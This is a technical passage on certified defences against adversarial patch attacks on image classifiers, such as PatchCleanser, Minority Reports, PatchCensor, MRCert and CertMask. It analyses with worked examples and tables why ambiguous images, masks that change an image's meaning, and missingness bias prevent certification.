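Results on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, suggest that the gap between clean and certified accuracy depends heavily on the list of possible labels. PatchCleanser with the vision transformer had 99.6% clean accuracy on ImageNette and certified 96.4% of the images against the 2% patch, a gap of 3.2 points compared with 21.8 on the full dataset. ImageNette photographs also contain background objects, but most of these objects don't belong to any of the ten classes. For example, one class is a breed of dog and none is a cat, so a cat beside the dog would have no label.

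This is only weak evidence that competing objects prevent many certificates on the full list of 1,000 classes. Lyu and colleagues point out that the ten ImageNette classes are also relatively easy to tell apart, so the shorter list removes both competing objects and confusion between similar breeds. Running a 1,000-class network on the ImageNette photographs would change only the list. If certificates disappeared, one could check the masked pictures to see whether the new label named another object or just a similar breed.

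### The single label and the defence

The defence arguably made no mistake in the original example when it answered "cat", since the photograph contains a cat and the cat is by far the largest thing in view. The answer counts as an error only because the test set allows one label per image. If a second photograph with the same content were labelled "cat", no classifier could match both labels, with or without an attacker.

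This argument holds for the clean answer but not for the certificate. Suppose the test set accepts either "dog" or "cat", and the classifier returns one of these for every pair of masks on the clean image. An attacker places a patch in the top left corner of the photograph, in rows and columns 0 to 31. The corner mask covers the patch, and the other 35 masks leave all of it visible. If the patch is strong enough, the classifier returns "toaster" under those 35 masks and "dog" under the corner mask. In the second round, the procedure adds the mask that covers the dog to the corner mask and gets "cat". Because the two labels differ, the procedure rejects the corner mask and returns "toaster".

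Both labels that broke the agreement were acceptable, but the final answer names nothing in the photograph. Accepting two labels has not restored the guarantee, because double-masking trusts a mask only if the label never changes after it. Extending the proof to a set of acceptable labels would require this kind of agreement after every first mask. Let $c(m)$ be the label that the classifier returns whenever mask $m$ is in place. Applying $m$ and $m'$ gives the same picture in either order, so

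$$c(m) = F(x \odot m \odot m') = c(m') \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and } m'.$$

All pairs must therefore produce the same label, which is almost the original condition. The only newly certified images would be those for which the classifier consistently returns an acceptable label other than the original, such as a photograph labelled "dog" that it always classifies as "cat". For a photograph whose predicted label changes from "dog" to "cat" when a mask hides the dog, better annotation corrects the score on the clean image but does not prevent the attack.

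The defence wrongly treats the disappearance of "dog" under one mask as evidence against the dog, even though that mask covered the dog. Object detectors, which find each object in an image and mark its position, do not need such a rule. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a masking defence for detectors, requires only that, for each object, at least one masked image removes the whole patch and keeps most of the object visible. Its masks cover the part of the image on one side of a horizontal or vertical line, and it may find different objects in different masked images. If the patch is in the top left corner, a mask over the top of the image could remove it and leave the whole dog and most of the cat in view. Another mask that hides the dog would not count as evidence against the dog.

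A detector can do this because its output can include both animals. An image classifier that returns one label must still choose between them, and replacing only the voting rule would not settle which to return. Jacob and colleagues certify each class separately, which changes the form of the output as well as the certification check.

Neither change helps when the dog fits under the patch, because a 30-pixel dog behind a 32-pixel patch is missing from the image under any system of labels. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) is about classifiers that label every pixel separately, so they don't have to choose between the objects in an image. The paper still lists small objects as a fundamental difficulty, because a patch can cover them so that even a person could not mark them correctly.

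## Single items whose meaning a mask changes

A photograph can fail certification even when it shows only one item. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, inspected images that their defence HiCert could not certify, and found two main groups. Some images contained items from different classes, such as a flagpole and a church. In others, a mask changed what a single item appeared to be. In their example, the classifier labels a combination lock "padlock", with 95% confidence, when the mask covers the dial, but "combination lock" when the mask covers another part of the picture.

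The mask has changed the image's meaning, because a careful person would also see a padlock. The classifier's label fits the visible pixels well, so training the classifier to recognise locks better would not help.

When a mask changes an image's meaning, the classifier is typically confident in the wrong label. HiCert, a defence that may raise an alarm instead of answering, can certify an image despite some wrong labels under masks, as long as the classifier gives all of them with low confidence. But a combination lock with its dial masked looks like an ordinary padlock, so the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence and HiCert does not certify the image. PatchCleanser ignores confidence, so a single wrong label under a mask is enough to prevent certification.

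The lock is a slightly awkward example because a padlock with a dial is both a padlock and a combination lock. "Padlock" was arguably correct before any masking, as "keyboard" was for the open laptop. Digits and road signs are clearer examples because a 7, for instance, is never also a 1.

### Hiding the part that separates two classes

Some classes differ only in one small part. A 120 speed-limit sign without its first digit reads 20, and an 8 without its lower left stroke looks like a 9. Dog breeds with similar coats may differ mainly in a marking or the shape of the tail. This might contribute to the low certified accuracy for Appenzellers, but nobody has checked.

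When two images with different labels look identical under the same mask, training cannot make both certifiable, but it can change which one is certified. Suppose a classifier returns "20" whenever a mask hides the area to the left of a visible 20. It then cannot certify the 120 sign. If training makes it return "120" instead, it can no longer certify a 20 sign that looks the same under that mask.

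On a real sign, though, the two cases would probably look different, because the 20 on a 20 sign is centered and the 20 that remains of a 120 is off to the right. A classifier could learn to use this difference and then certify both signs. A hidden part is therefore unrecoverable only if nothing else in the picture reveals it. A person who doesn't consider the position of the digits may see a 20 even when the picture contains enough information to rule it out.

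In the CertMask paper, Lyu and colleagues compare two mask layouts that both cover every patch six times. One layout repeats a single grid of masks, and the other shifts the grid each time. With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a patch covering 3% of the pixels, the repeated grid certified 78.6% of images and the shifted grids 74.0%. They attribute the difference to shifted masks being more likely to disrupt "semantically important areas". This comparison is the paper's closest evidence, since it shows no images that failed because they contained several objects or because a mask changed their meaning.

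Their formulas suggest a simple reason. With their 56-pixel masks and a patch about 39 pixels wide, the repeated grid has about 196 mask positions and the shifted grids have about 1,080. If a certificate requires the right label at every position, the shifted grids have over five times as many chances to hide a decisive part. The extra positions would also allow more failures from competing objects and ordinary classifier errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning changes.

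### A house number drawn to scale

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of photographs of digits. Each 32-by-32-pixel image is centred on one digit and has one of ten labels. The attacker controls a 5-by-5-pixel square, or 2.4% of the image.

They enlarge each image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so one original pixel becomes a block of 7 by 7 and the patch becomes 35 pixels wide. With six masks per axis, the formulas for the covering set give

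$$s = \left\lceil \frac{224 - 35 + 1}{6} \right\rceil = 32, \qquad m = 35 + 32 - 1 = 66.$$

A mask 66 pixels wide covers 66/7, or about 9.4, original pixels, which is a large part of a digit. The drawing shows a 7 that is 12 pixels wide and 20 high, with strokes 4 pixels thick and a straight stem on the right. The left copy has no mask, and the right copy has one of the 36 masks. Each character stands for an area one pixel wide and two pixels high, `#` marks the digit, `M` marks the mask, and the mask's edges are rounded to whole characters.

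```
................................    ................................
................................    ................................
................................    .........MMMMMMMMM..............
..........############..........    .........MMMMMMMMM####..........
..........############..........    .........MMMMMMMMM####..........
..................####..........    .........MMMMMMMMM####..........
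..................####..........    .........MMMMMMMMM####..........
..................####..........    ..................####..........
..................####..........    ..................####..........
..................####..........    ..................####..........
..................####..........    ..................####..........
..................####..........    ..................####..........
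..................####..........    ..................####..........
................................    ................................
................................    ................................
................................    ................................
```

The mask hides the whole bar to the left of the stem and takes about half a pixel off the stem. If the 7 is white on a black plate and the mask is black, the mask blends into the plate and leaves a white vertical stroke, which reads as a 1. If the 7 is black on a white wall, the same mask looks like a solid black square attached to the top of the stem, and the result resembles a 9 with its loop filled in.

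This mask appears in 36 of the 666 masked versions that the defender checks, so the classifier has to return "7" for all 36. It could do so by using position, because a lone 1 would normally be in the middle of the image and this stem is four pixels to the right. A classifier trained on masked digits might learn that an off-centre stem next to a block usually belongs to a 7.

Position also determines whether any defence could certify this image. The hidden part of the bar is 8 pixels wide and 4 high, so two 5-pixel patches can cover it. If the set could also contain a 1 with its stem in exactly the same place, the two-region limit would rule out certifying both images. An attacker could produce the same image, a stem with a short stub, by painting out most of the 7's bar or by painting a stub onto the 1. If every digit is properly centred, no such 1 exists and the limit does not apply to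 this pair.

The mask hides about 89 original pixels, but the attacker controls only 25 of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future defences use the content under the mask for cases where the mask changes the image's meaning but the patch cannot. This is difficult because the defender does not know which of the hidden pixels the attacker changed.

### When the mask looks like an object or a stroke

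The black 7 with a black mask shows that a blank region can carry meaning. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of PatchCleanser that masking might change the meaning of images in special tasks, for example when a classifier is trained to recognise masks. They suggest colouring the defence's masks and training the classifier to tell them from the masks it is meant to recognise, but they did not test this.

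They do not say what sort of mask they mean, but a classifier that checks whether people are wearing face masks would have this problem. A black block over the nose and mouth of a bare face looks much like a black face mask, so the classifier might return "wearing a mask", and a person might agree.

Classifiers also misread blank regions that would not fool a person. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* because many tools for explaining a classifier blank out parts of an image and measure how the label changes. They call the resulting distortion missingness bias, meaning that the classifier responds to the blank regions themselves when it should use the rest of the image.

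Researchers tested a ResNet, a network that slides small filters across the image, on ImageNet photographs with squares of 16 by 16 pixels painted black. The ResNet labelled a partly blacked-out flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. When a random half of each image was removed, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its labels changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first, so the loss of useful content cannot be the main cause. With a quarter of the image gone, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

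A careful person would not mistake a flatworm behind black squares for a crossword puzzle, so most of these errors come from the classifier and not from a change in meaning. They matter here because they prevent certification just as a change in meaning does, but how much they affect PatchCleanser is uncertain. Jain and colleagues removed many scattered squares, while double-masking hides at most 16% of an ImageNet photograph in one or two solid blocks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses the bias and suggests that random removal can change the label more than orderly removal, because the pattern of gaps adds information. A ResNet may therefore react less to PatchCleanser's plain blocks than to many small, scattered squares.

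### Whether coloured masks could work

Changing the colour does not weaken the proof. Let $c$ be the fill colour, and let $m$ be 0 inside the mask and 1 elsewhere. The classifier then receives

$$m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot c.$$

If the mask covers the attacker's patch, this picture is the same for the clean and the attacked image for any $c$, and the proof relies only on that. The colour must be fixed in advance and not depend on the hidden pixels. It should also be the same for every mask, because if two overlapping masks had different colours, the picture would depend on which one the defender applied first.

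An attacker can paint a patch the same colour as the defender's masks, perhaps to make the classifier treat it as a mask. This cannot invalidate a certificate, because the certificate covers patches with any content.

Changing the mask's colour alone is unlikely to be enough. Jain and colleagues compared eight fill colours using LIME, a method that scores each part of an image by blanking parts out and recording the effect. For the ResNet, scores from different colours agreed little better than random scores would. A network without special training therefore reacts to the particular colour, and a magenta mask might replace one set of misreadings with another.

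Training is the better-supported part of the suggestion. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the squares removed at random, its labels changed much less often under masking. If training images often contain blocks and the correct label never depends on them, training pushes the classifier to ignore them. A special colour would matter mainly when black shapes already carry meaning in the task, as with face masks or painted numerals. In those tasks the classifier cannot learn to ignore black shapes altogether, but it could learn to ignore masks in a colour that is rare in the images.

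But no colour can restore what the mask hides. If two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only under the mask, then

$$m \odot x_1 + (1 - m) \odot c = m \odot x_2 + (1 - m) \odot c \quad \text{for every colour } c.$$

A magenta block over the mouth no longer looks like a black face mask, but it still hides whether the person is wearing one. Unless straps or edges are visible outside the block, the covered picture is the same with or without a face mask, so at most one of the two original images can be certified. Similarly, a red mask on the black 7 no longer looks like the loop of a 9, but the hidden area could still contain the bar of a 7, the loop of a 9 or nothing.

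With a vision transformer, the defender can also avoid misread blocks by leaving out the hidden tiles instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues tried this with a small transformer and found that, without any retraining, the labels largely stayed the same or changed to related ones. PatchCleanser blanks pixels so that it can work with any network, but in the standard ImageNet setting its masks would need only a small adjustment to line up with the tiles. If the 64-pixel masks start at pixels 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160, each one covers whole 16-pixel tiles, and every possible 32-pixel patch still fits inside at least one of the 36 masks. The guarantee holds because leaving out the tiles under that mask removes all of the attacker's pixels. This still hides the same parts of the image, so it would not help with the 120 sign or the white 7.

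### Certified accuracy on house numbers and flowers

Xiang and colleagues also compared the certified accuracy of classifiers trained in the ordinary way and classifiers trained on blanked-out images. The comparison gives some indication of how many certificates are refused because a mask hides part of the item, and how many because the classifier handles blank blocks badly.

| Dataset and patch size | Network | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, trained with masks | Clean accuracy, trained with masks |
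|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 2.4% | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% | 96.9% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | Vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% | 97.8% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | ResMLP | 8.8% | 57.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Vision transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% | 98.7% |
| Flowers-102, 2% | ResNet | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| Flowers-102, 2% | Vision transformer | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

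The ordinary ResNet could certify almost no SVHN images, although its defended clean accuracy was 96.6%. Training with masks raised the certified share by 64.4 points on the same test images, with the same patch and masks. So for at least 64.4% of the images, the visible pixels were enough for a mask-trained network to return the right label under every pair of masks. The ordinary network failed on these images because it could not use those pixels, so most of its failures were classifier errors, in a broad sense that includes missingness bias.

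Some of the new certificates may come from a learned preference for one digit over another. If the visible strokes fit both a 7 and a 1, training can lead the network to return "7" every time, which certifies the 7 but not the 1. Because this preference helps one digit and hurts the other, it probably explains only part of such a large rise across ten digits.

The ordinary ResNet's high clean accuracy also suggests that masks rarely changed a digit's meaning in a stable way. If one mask turned a 7 into a 1 and the network kept returning "1" under every second mask, double-masking would usually return "1" for the clean image. The defended network was wrong on only 3.4% of clean images, so this cannot have happened often. For most uncertified images, the wrong label must have either appeared only under two masks or changed when the procedure added a second one. This evidence is weaker than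 it seems, because a second mask can cover almost half the height of the remaining stem, and that alone may change the answer of a network not trained on masked images.

Training raised the transformer's certified accuracy on SVHN by 53.3 points, whereas Jain and colleagues found that on ImageNet a transformer gained little from retraining. One likely reason for the difference is that PatchCleanser painted over the hidden regions, while Jain and colleagues left the tiles out. Another is that digits consist of plain strokes with sharp edges, so a plain block with sharp edges can easily look like a stroke or interrupt one. Running the SVHN test with the tiles left out would help separate these explanations.

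After training, the transformer labelled 26.1% of SVHN images correctly but could not certify them. On CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, the figure was 9.6%. Both datasets have ten classes and 32-pixel images, and the tests used the same patch and masks. Masks therefore cause more trouble for digits than for animals and vehicles, which would make sense if a single stroke often distinguishes one digit from another.

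Neighbouring digits make this result harder to interpret. Many house numbers have more than one digit, so an image centred on one digit often includes parts of others. The 7 in the drawing leaves 10 pixels free on each side, enough for most of another digit. Two masks, one above the other, can cover an area about 9 pixels wide and 18 high, enough to hide a narrow 1 completely. If a 5 is visible beside the 1, the network may then return "5" because the 5 is a competing object, not because the masks made the 1 look like a different digit.

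This affects both the rise in certified accuracy and the remaining gap. Training with masks may have taught the networks to ignore digits at the sides even when a block covers the middle, so some of the new certificates may not come from recognising incomplete digits. Xiang and colleagues report only the totals, but one could separate the causes by comparing the wrong label with the neighbouring digits in each failed image, or by repeating the test on house numbers with a single digit.

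On Flowers-102, the transformer certified 96.3% of images even with ordinary training, and 98.0% after training with masks. Many flower categories look alike, so similarity between classes is not enough to make masks often change an image's meaning. Flowers probably resist such changes because their colour and petal shape appear in many places, so two masks rarely hide them all, and because a black rectangle does not look like a flower. A 7, by contrast, has only one top bar, which a single mask can cover.

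## Telling an ambiguous image from an attacked one

When a classifier is in use, the defender has no true label to check its predictions against and sees only that the predicted label changes when masks cover different parts of the image. A patch can cause such changes, but they can also occur on a clean photograph of a small dog beside a large cat, or on a clean 7 when a mask covers its bar.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, give an example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their classifier labelled most masked versions of one clean digit "3" but a cluster of neighbouring versions "5". They point out that an attacker who put a patch on a 5 could have produced the same pattern. The labels alone do not distinguish the two cases, so the defence has to treat them alike. Double-masking always returns a label, even for the clean photograph of the dog and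 cat, which it labels "cat". Other defences raise an alarm instead of returning a label.

### How Minority Reports raises an alarm

For a digit 28 pixels wide and a 5-pixel patch, Minority Reports moves a 7-pixel mask across the image one pixel at a time, which gives 484 masked versions. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring masks hides any patch that lies at least two pixels from the edge. (Nearer the edge, the same protection would need masks that extend past the image.)

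A block votes for a label if the classifier returns that label under all nine masks, and otherwise it abstains. If the blocks vote for two different labels, the defence raises an alarm. If they vote for only one, it returns that label.

A clean image has a certificate if every block votes for the correct label. A patch cannot affect the block of masks that hides it, so at least one correct vote remains. If the attacker gets another block to vote for a wrong label, the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the correct label. This guarantee is weaker than PatchCleanser's, which does not allow alarms.

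### The trade between false alarms and certificates

The simple rule raises a false alarm on the clean "3". To make false alarms rarer, McCoyd and colleagues let a block vote for a label only if the classifier's average confidence in that label, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the blocks that had voted "5" abstain, and the defence returns "3" without an alarm.

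However, a patch placed where the blocks abstain could go undetected, so the image still has no certificate. For an ambiguous image like this one, the threshold affects only whether the user gets an alarm or an answer. Confidence is also an unreliable way to recognise harmless disagreement, since the combination lock was confidently labelled "padlock".

McCoyd and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a 5-pixel patch. They counted an alarm on an unattacked image as an error when calculating clean accuracy.

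| Confidence threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (correct label or alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Middle | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| High | 92.4% | 43.8% |

The network alone labels 92.5% of the unmasked images correctly. With a low threshold, the defence loses 13.7 points of accuracy, presumably mostly to false alarms, but can certify nearly every image it still labels correctly. With a high threshold, it loses almost no accuracy on clean images but certifies fewer than half of them.

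Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports on ImageNet with their own vision transformer and masks, against the 2% patch. It certified up to 74.3% of the images, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Certification is easier for Minority Reports because it only has to detect a patch, so it doesn't need the second round of masks used to recover the correct label. But when they set the threshold to give a clean accuracy of around 84%, about the same as PatchCleanser's, Minority Reports certified only about 60%. It therefore has an advantage only if the user accepts more errors and false alarms on clean images.

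### What an alarm gains and costs on an ambiguous image

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) uses a simpler rule. It returns the label of the unmasked image and adds a warning if any single mask changes that label. With the standard 36 masks, this rule would trigger a warning on the dog-and-cat photograph, because the mask over the dog changes "dog" to "cat". The user loses a correct answer but avoids the wrong one that double-masking gives. A person who then looks at the photograph can see both animals.

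The alarm also limits what an attacker can achieve, even on an image without a certificate. Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one and $m^*$ a mask that hides the patch. If there is no alarm, every masked label equals the unmasked one, so

$$F(x') = F(x' \odot m^*) = F(x \odot m^*).$$

The last term does not depend on the patch's content. An attacker who avoids setting off the alarm can therefore produce only labels that the classifier already gives to some masked version of the clean image. For the dog-and-cat photograph, these are "dog" and "cat". By contrast, an attacker can make double-masking return "toaster" for the same photograph.

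Producing "cat" may be easy, though. The attacker can place the patch on the dog, where only the dog mask hides all of it. If the patch is strong enough to produce "cat" in the unmasked picture and under the other 35 masks, every label is "cat" and the attacked photograph raises no alarm, even though the clean one does.

Frequent false alarms also make real attacks harder to identify. On ImageNet, the network behind PatchCensor labels 81.8% of clean images correctly. The share both labelled correctly and free of an alarm is 69.4% in the paper's results table and 67.1% in its abstract. At least 12.4% of clean images therefore get a correct label with a warning attached. If one image in a thousand carried a patch, 100,000 images would include 100 attacks and more than 12,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Some of these false alarms come from ordinary classifier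 errors rather than ambiguous images, but the user cannot tell which.

Small objects make alarms more frequent. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 20 pixels and padded them back to 32. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 96.7%, but the figures imply that the share of clean images raising an alarm grew from 11% to 33%. Answers given without an alarm were still right more than 99.7% of the time. These pictures mostly show one object, so the test does not cover a small object beside a dominant one.

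Whether an alarm is acceptable depends on what happens next. Huang and colleagues imagine a driving assistant that hands control to the driver or acts cautiously. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can force such a defence to raise alarms constantly, which could disable an autonomous vehicle with no driver to take over.

### What a certificate means without a true label

With the classifier's own answer in place of the true label, PatchCleanser's check for a received image $\hat{x}$ becomes

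$$F(\hat{x} \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = F(\hat{x}) \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1.$$

If this check passes, double-masking gives the same answer for $\hat{x}$ and for every patched version of it, but that answer may still be wrong.

Suppose a different classifier tends to name the largest animal and returns "cat" for the unmasked dog-and-cat photograph. Two masks hide at most 36% of the cat, so the classifier could easily return "cat" under every pair. The photograph then passes the check, and no single patch within the size limit can change the answer, even though the test set's label is "dog".

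Huang and colleagues therefore call their guarantee statistical. They use labelled test images to estimate how often an answer will be both correct and robust, and assume that the images the system later receives will resemble the test images. This is reasonable for an average, but it could badly mislead someone whose camera mostly captures small labelled objects next to large ones.

A certificate without a label can still show that the defence gives a possibly attacked image the same answer as the original. If an attacker made $x'$ by changing one region of $x$, then changing that region back turns $x'$ into $x$, so $x$ is one of the patched versions of $x'$. If no patch can change the defence's answer for $x'$, its answer for $x$ must be the same. Zhou and colleagues take this argument from the 2022 work on semantic segmentation.

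For a defence with alarms, the argument proves only that the original image either gets the same label or would itself have raised an alarm. The dog-and-cat photograph with a patch on the dog is an example of the second case, so the absence of an alarm does not rule out an attack on an ambiguous image.

### Why attacked images lose their certificates

Double-masking has no alarm, so the argument applies to it in full. But the check above never certifies a successfully attacked version of a certified image. If $x$ passes the check, the classifier returns $F(x)$ under every mask. Suppose a patch turns $x$ into $x'$ and changes the unmasked label, so that $F(x') \neq F(x)$. The classifier still returns $F(x)$ under the mask that hides the patch. This differs from the unmasked label, so the check fails, although the defence may still recover the right answer.

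Using more masks in the same procedure does not help. It extends the clean image's guarantee to more patches, but the check still compares every masked label with the label the attacker changed.

MRCert, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this by using different conditions for images that look clean and images that look attacked. It goes through the following steps in order and stops at the first one whose condition holds.

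| Step | Condition | Answer | Extra condition for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The label under every two masks matches the unmasked label | The unmasked label | The label also matches under every three masks |
| 2 | The label under some first mask stays the same after any two further masks | The label under that first mask | The label stays the same after any three further masks |
| 3 | The label under some pair of masks stays the same after any two further masks | The label under that pair | No certificate available |
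| 4 | None of the above | The unmasked label | No certificate available |

Step 2 is meant for an image with one patch. The first mask hides the patch, and the other labels are then compared with the label under that mask instead of the unmasked label. A certificate needs up to four masks because it must also hold if an attacker adds another patch to the attacked image. One of the three other masks can hide the added patch, and the remaining two repeat the test that the answer depends on.

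If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert returns the correct label with a certificate for that image and every version of it with one patch. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images meet this condition for 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the image, and 15.6% do for 32-pixel patches.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. The undefended network mislabelled 427 of them (85.4%). MRCert returned the true label with a certificate for about 150 of those 427 (35.1%). PatchCURE, which checks two masks, certified none of them, as the proof predicts. But over all 500 images, PatchCURE returned the true label more often than MRCert, at 67.6% compared with 62.4%. MRCert's advantage here is therefore that it shows users which answers to rely on. With 32-pixel patches, the network mislabelled every image and MRCert certified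 24.8%.

### Ambiguous images under MRCert

Zhou and colleagues report results by dataset, not by what the images show, so readers have to infer the effect on ambiguous images from the conditions.

More masks can hide more of the labelled object. Four of the standard masks can hide an object 97 pixels wide and high. In the photograph of a large dog beside a large cat, four masks can cover up to about 84% of the dog, while two can cover only half. Hiding a group of three small dogs takes at least three masks. Many photographs with competing objects that PatchCleanser could certify would therefore fail MRCert's conditions.

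The stricter conditions can also prevent errors. If a mask hides the first digit of a 120 sign, double-masking returns "20" only if that label stays the same under any one further mask. MRCert's second step requires it to stay the same under any two, which is harder because two masks can hide more of the remaining digits. If no pair of masks gives a stable label either, MRCert returns the correct unmasked label, "120".

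But the third step can introduce an error that double-masking avoids. For the photograph with two 50-pixel dogs and a large cat, double-masking returns "dog" if the classifier returns "dog" whenever at least half of either dog is visible. MRCert's first step fails because the pair of masks that hides both dogs changes the label to "cat". Its second step fails because two further masks can hide both dogs after any first mask. In the third step, the pair that hides both dogs gives "cat", and two further masks cover at most 36% of the cat. If the classifier still recognises the cat, MRCert returns "cat" for a clean photograph that the undefended classifier labels correctly.

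Such errors have little net effect on ImageNet, where MRCert's clean accuracy is 81.3% for 16-pixel patches and PatchCURE's is 81.6%. Zhou and colleagues warn that a defence that misclassifies the original image can certify a wrong answer for an attacked version. They make this point about a less accurate competing defence, but it also applies to the 18.7% of clean images that MRCert gets wrong.

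## How far training and smaller masks reduce these failures

A defender can get more correct labels under masks by training the classifier on images with missing pieces or by using smaller masks. Both raise certified accuracy without changing the proof. CertMask reports a larger gain, but that gain comes from checking something different.

### Training with random masks

Xiang and colleagues used Random Cutout, which blanks out random blocks of each training image and keeps the original label. They placed two squares of 128 by 128 pixels on each 224-pixel image. Together they can hide up to 63% of the image, whereas two of the defence's masks hide at most 16%. The network therefore trains on harder images than most of those it must label for a certificate.

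The table gives certified accuracy against a 2% patch, or 2.4% for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Random Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | ResMLP | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| ImageNette | ResNet | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| ImageNette | Vision transformer | 94.2% | 96.4% |
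| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 18.8% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 54.2% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet, the choice of network matters more than the training. Random Cutout improves the ResNet by 11.4 points, but the ResNet still certifies fewer images than a vision transformer trained without it. Xiang and colleagues think the transformer does better because its design copes with missing pixels. The transformer and ResMLP gain little from Random Cutout, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet.

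Training also leaves more images uncertified when there are many classes. After Random Cutout training, the transformer labels 92.7% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly and certifies 69.2%. The gap is 23.5 points, compared with 9.6 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### Training with the most damaging masks

Random squares often miss the part of the picture that matters. Saha and colleagues therefore look for the pair of masks that does the most damage to each training image. They measure damage by the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. Finding the worst pair among 36 masks would take 666 predictions per image, every time the image comes up in training. Their method, Greedy Cutout, searches in two rounds:

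1. Apply each mask on its own and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each mask in turn, and keep the second mask that gives the highest loss.

The network then trains on the picture with both masks applied, under its original label. With 36 masks, the search takes 72 predictions. The search can miss the worst pair, for instance when two masks are harmful only together. In the photograph with two small dogs and a cat, hiding one dog may barely change the loss, so the first round may select a mask elsewhere in the picture.

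Training with Greedy Cutout instead of Random Cutout raised the vision transformer's certified accuracy against a 3% patch on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. The defence gained about four certificates for every correct clean answer it lost, which is worthwhile only if the user expects attacks. Even after this training, the classifier labels 19.7% of the images correctly but can't certify them.

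### Why more masks hide less

With more masks, each one has to account for fewer patch positions and can therefore be smaller. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the sizes are:

| Masks | Side of each mask | Share of the picture | Masked pictures to check for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 pixels | 33% | 10 |
| 9 | 96 pixels | 18% | 45 |
| 16 | 80 pixels | 13% | 136 |
| 36 | 64 pixels | 8% | 666 |
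| 100 | 51 pixels | 5% | 5,050 |
| 400 | 41 pixels | 3% | 80,200 |

The mask can never be smaller than the patch, so adding more masks soon helps less. Going from 4 masks to 36 halves the side of the mask, but going to 400 shortens it by only another third. Xiang and colleagues certified 44.3% of images with 4 masks and 62.2% with 36, with the gains leveling off over that range. Clean accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.8%.

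With more masks, the classifier must also get more masked pictures right. In another of their tests, against a patch 112 pixels wide, the 36 masks had to be 130 pixels wide, almost the same as the 128-pixel masks in the four-mask set. Certified accuracy was 20.5% with 36 masks and 44.3% with four. The four masks all sit in the corners, whereas the 36 include several near the middle, where the main object often is. So the gain from 4 masks to 36 against the small patch came from the smaller mask size, which outweighed the loss from the extra positions.

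On one graphics card, the time per image rose from 79 to 672 milliseconds. The undefended transformer takes 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, so the slower defence averages about 40 predictions per clean image. Most clean images evidently stop after the first round of 36. An image that goes to the second round requires at least 72 predictions, or 1.2 seconds, and the worst case of 666 would take about 11 seconds without parallel hardware.

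For the photograph with the 50-pixel dog and the large cat, the defender would need far more than 36 masks. With 144 masks, a single mask can still hide 92% of the dog, and with 400 it can hide 67%. If the classifier returns "dog" whenever at least half of the dog is visible, as assumed earlier, the masks must be no wider than 35 pixels to rule out the clean error. That takes 2,401 masks and about 40 seconds per image. Even then, a certificate isn't guaranteed, because two masks exactly the size of the patch can still hide 74% of the dog, and the classifier would have to recognise the rest beside a whole cat.

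### CertMask's masks and its single round

CertMask (Lyu et al., AAAI proceedings, March 2026) drops the second round. Its layout starts from the same geometry as PatchCleanser's. A 48-pixel mask hides a whole 32-pixel patch if the patch's centre falls within the middle 16 pixels of the mask. With these 16-pixel stretches laid end to end, 14 masks span the 224 pixels of one axis, and 14 × 14 = 196 masks cover every patch once.

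For $k$-fold coverage with $k = 3 \times 2 = 6$, Lyu and colleagues shift the grid instead of repeating it, so that a new mask starts every 16/3 pixels horizontally and every 8 pixels vertically. Masks that run over one edge continue at the opposite edge. For an image of side $L$, a mask of side $M$ and a patch of side $p$, the number of masks is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{3L}{M - p} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2L}{M - p} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176.$$

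The single round relies on six of the 1,176 predictions being made on images that contain none of the attacker's pixels. If the classifier handles single masks well, these six predictions give the true label. The attacker controls the other 1,170 and turns them into "toaster". The voting rule returns any label that appears exactly six times, as the true label does here.

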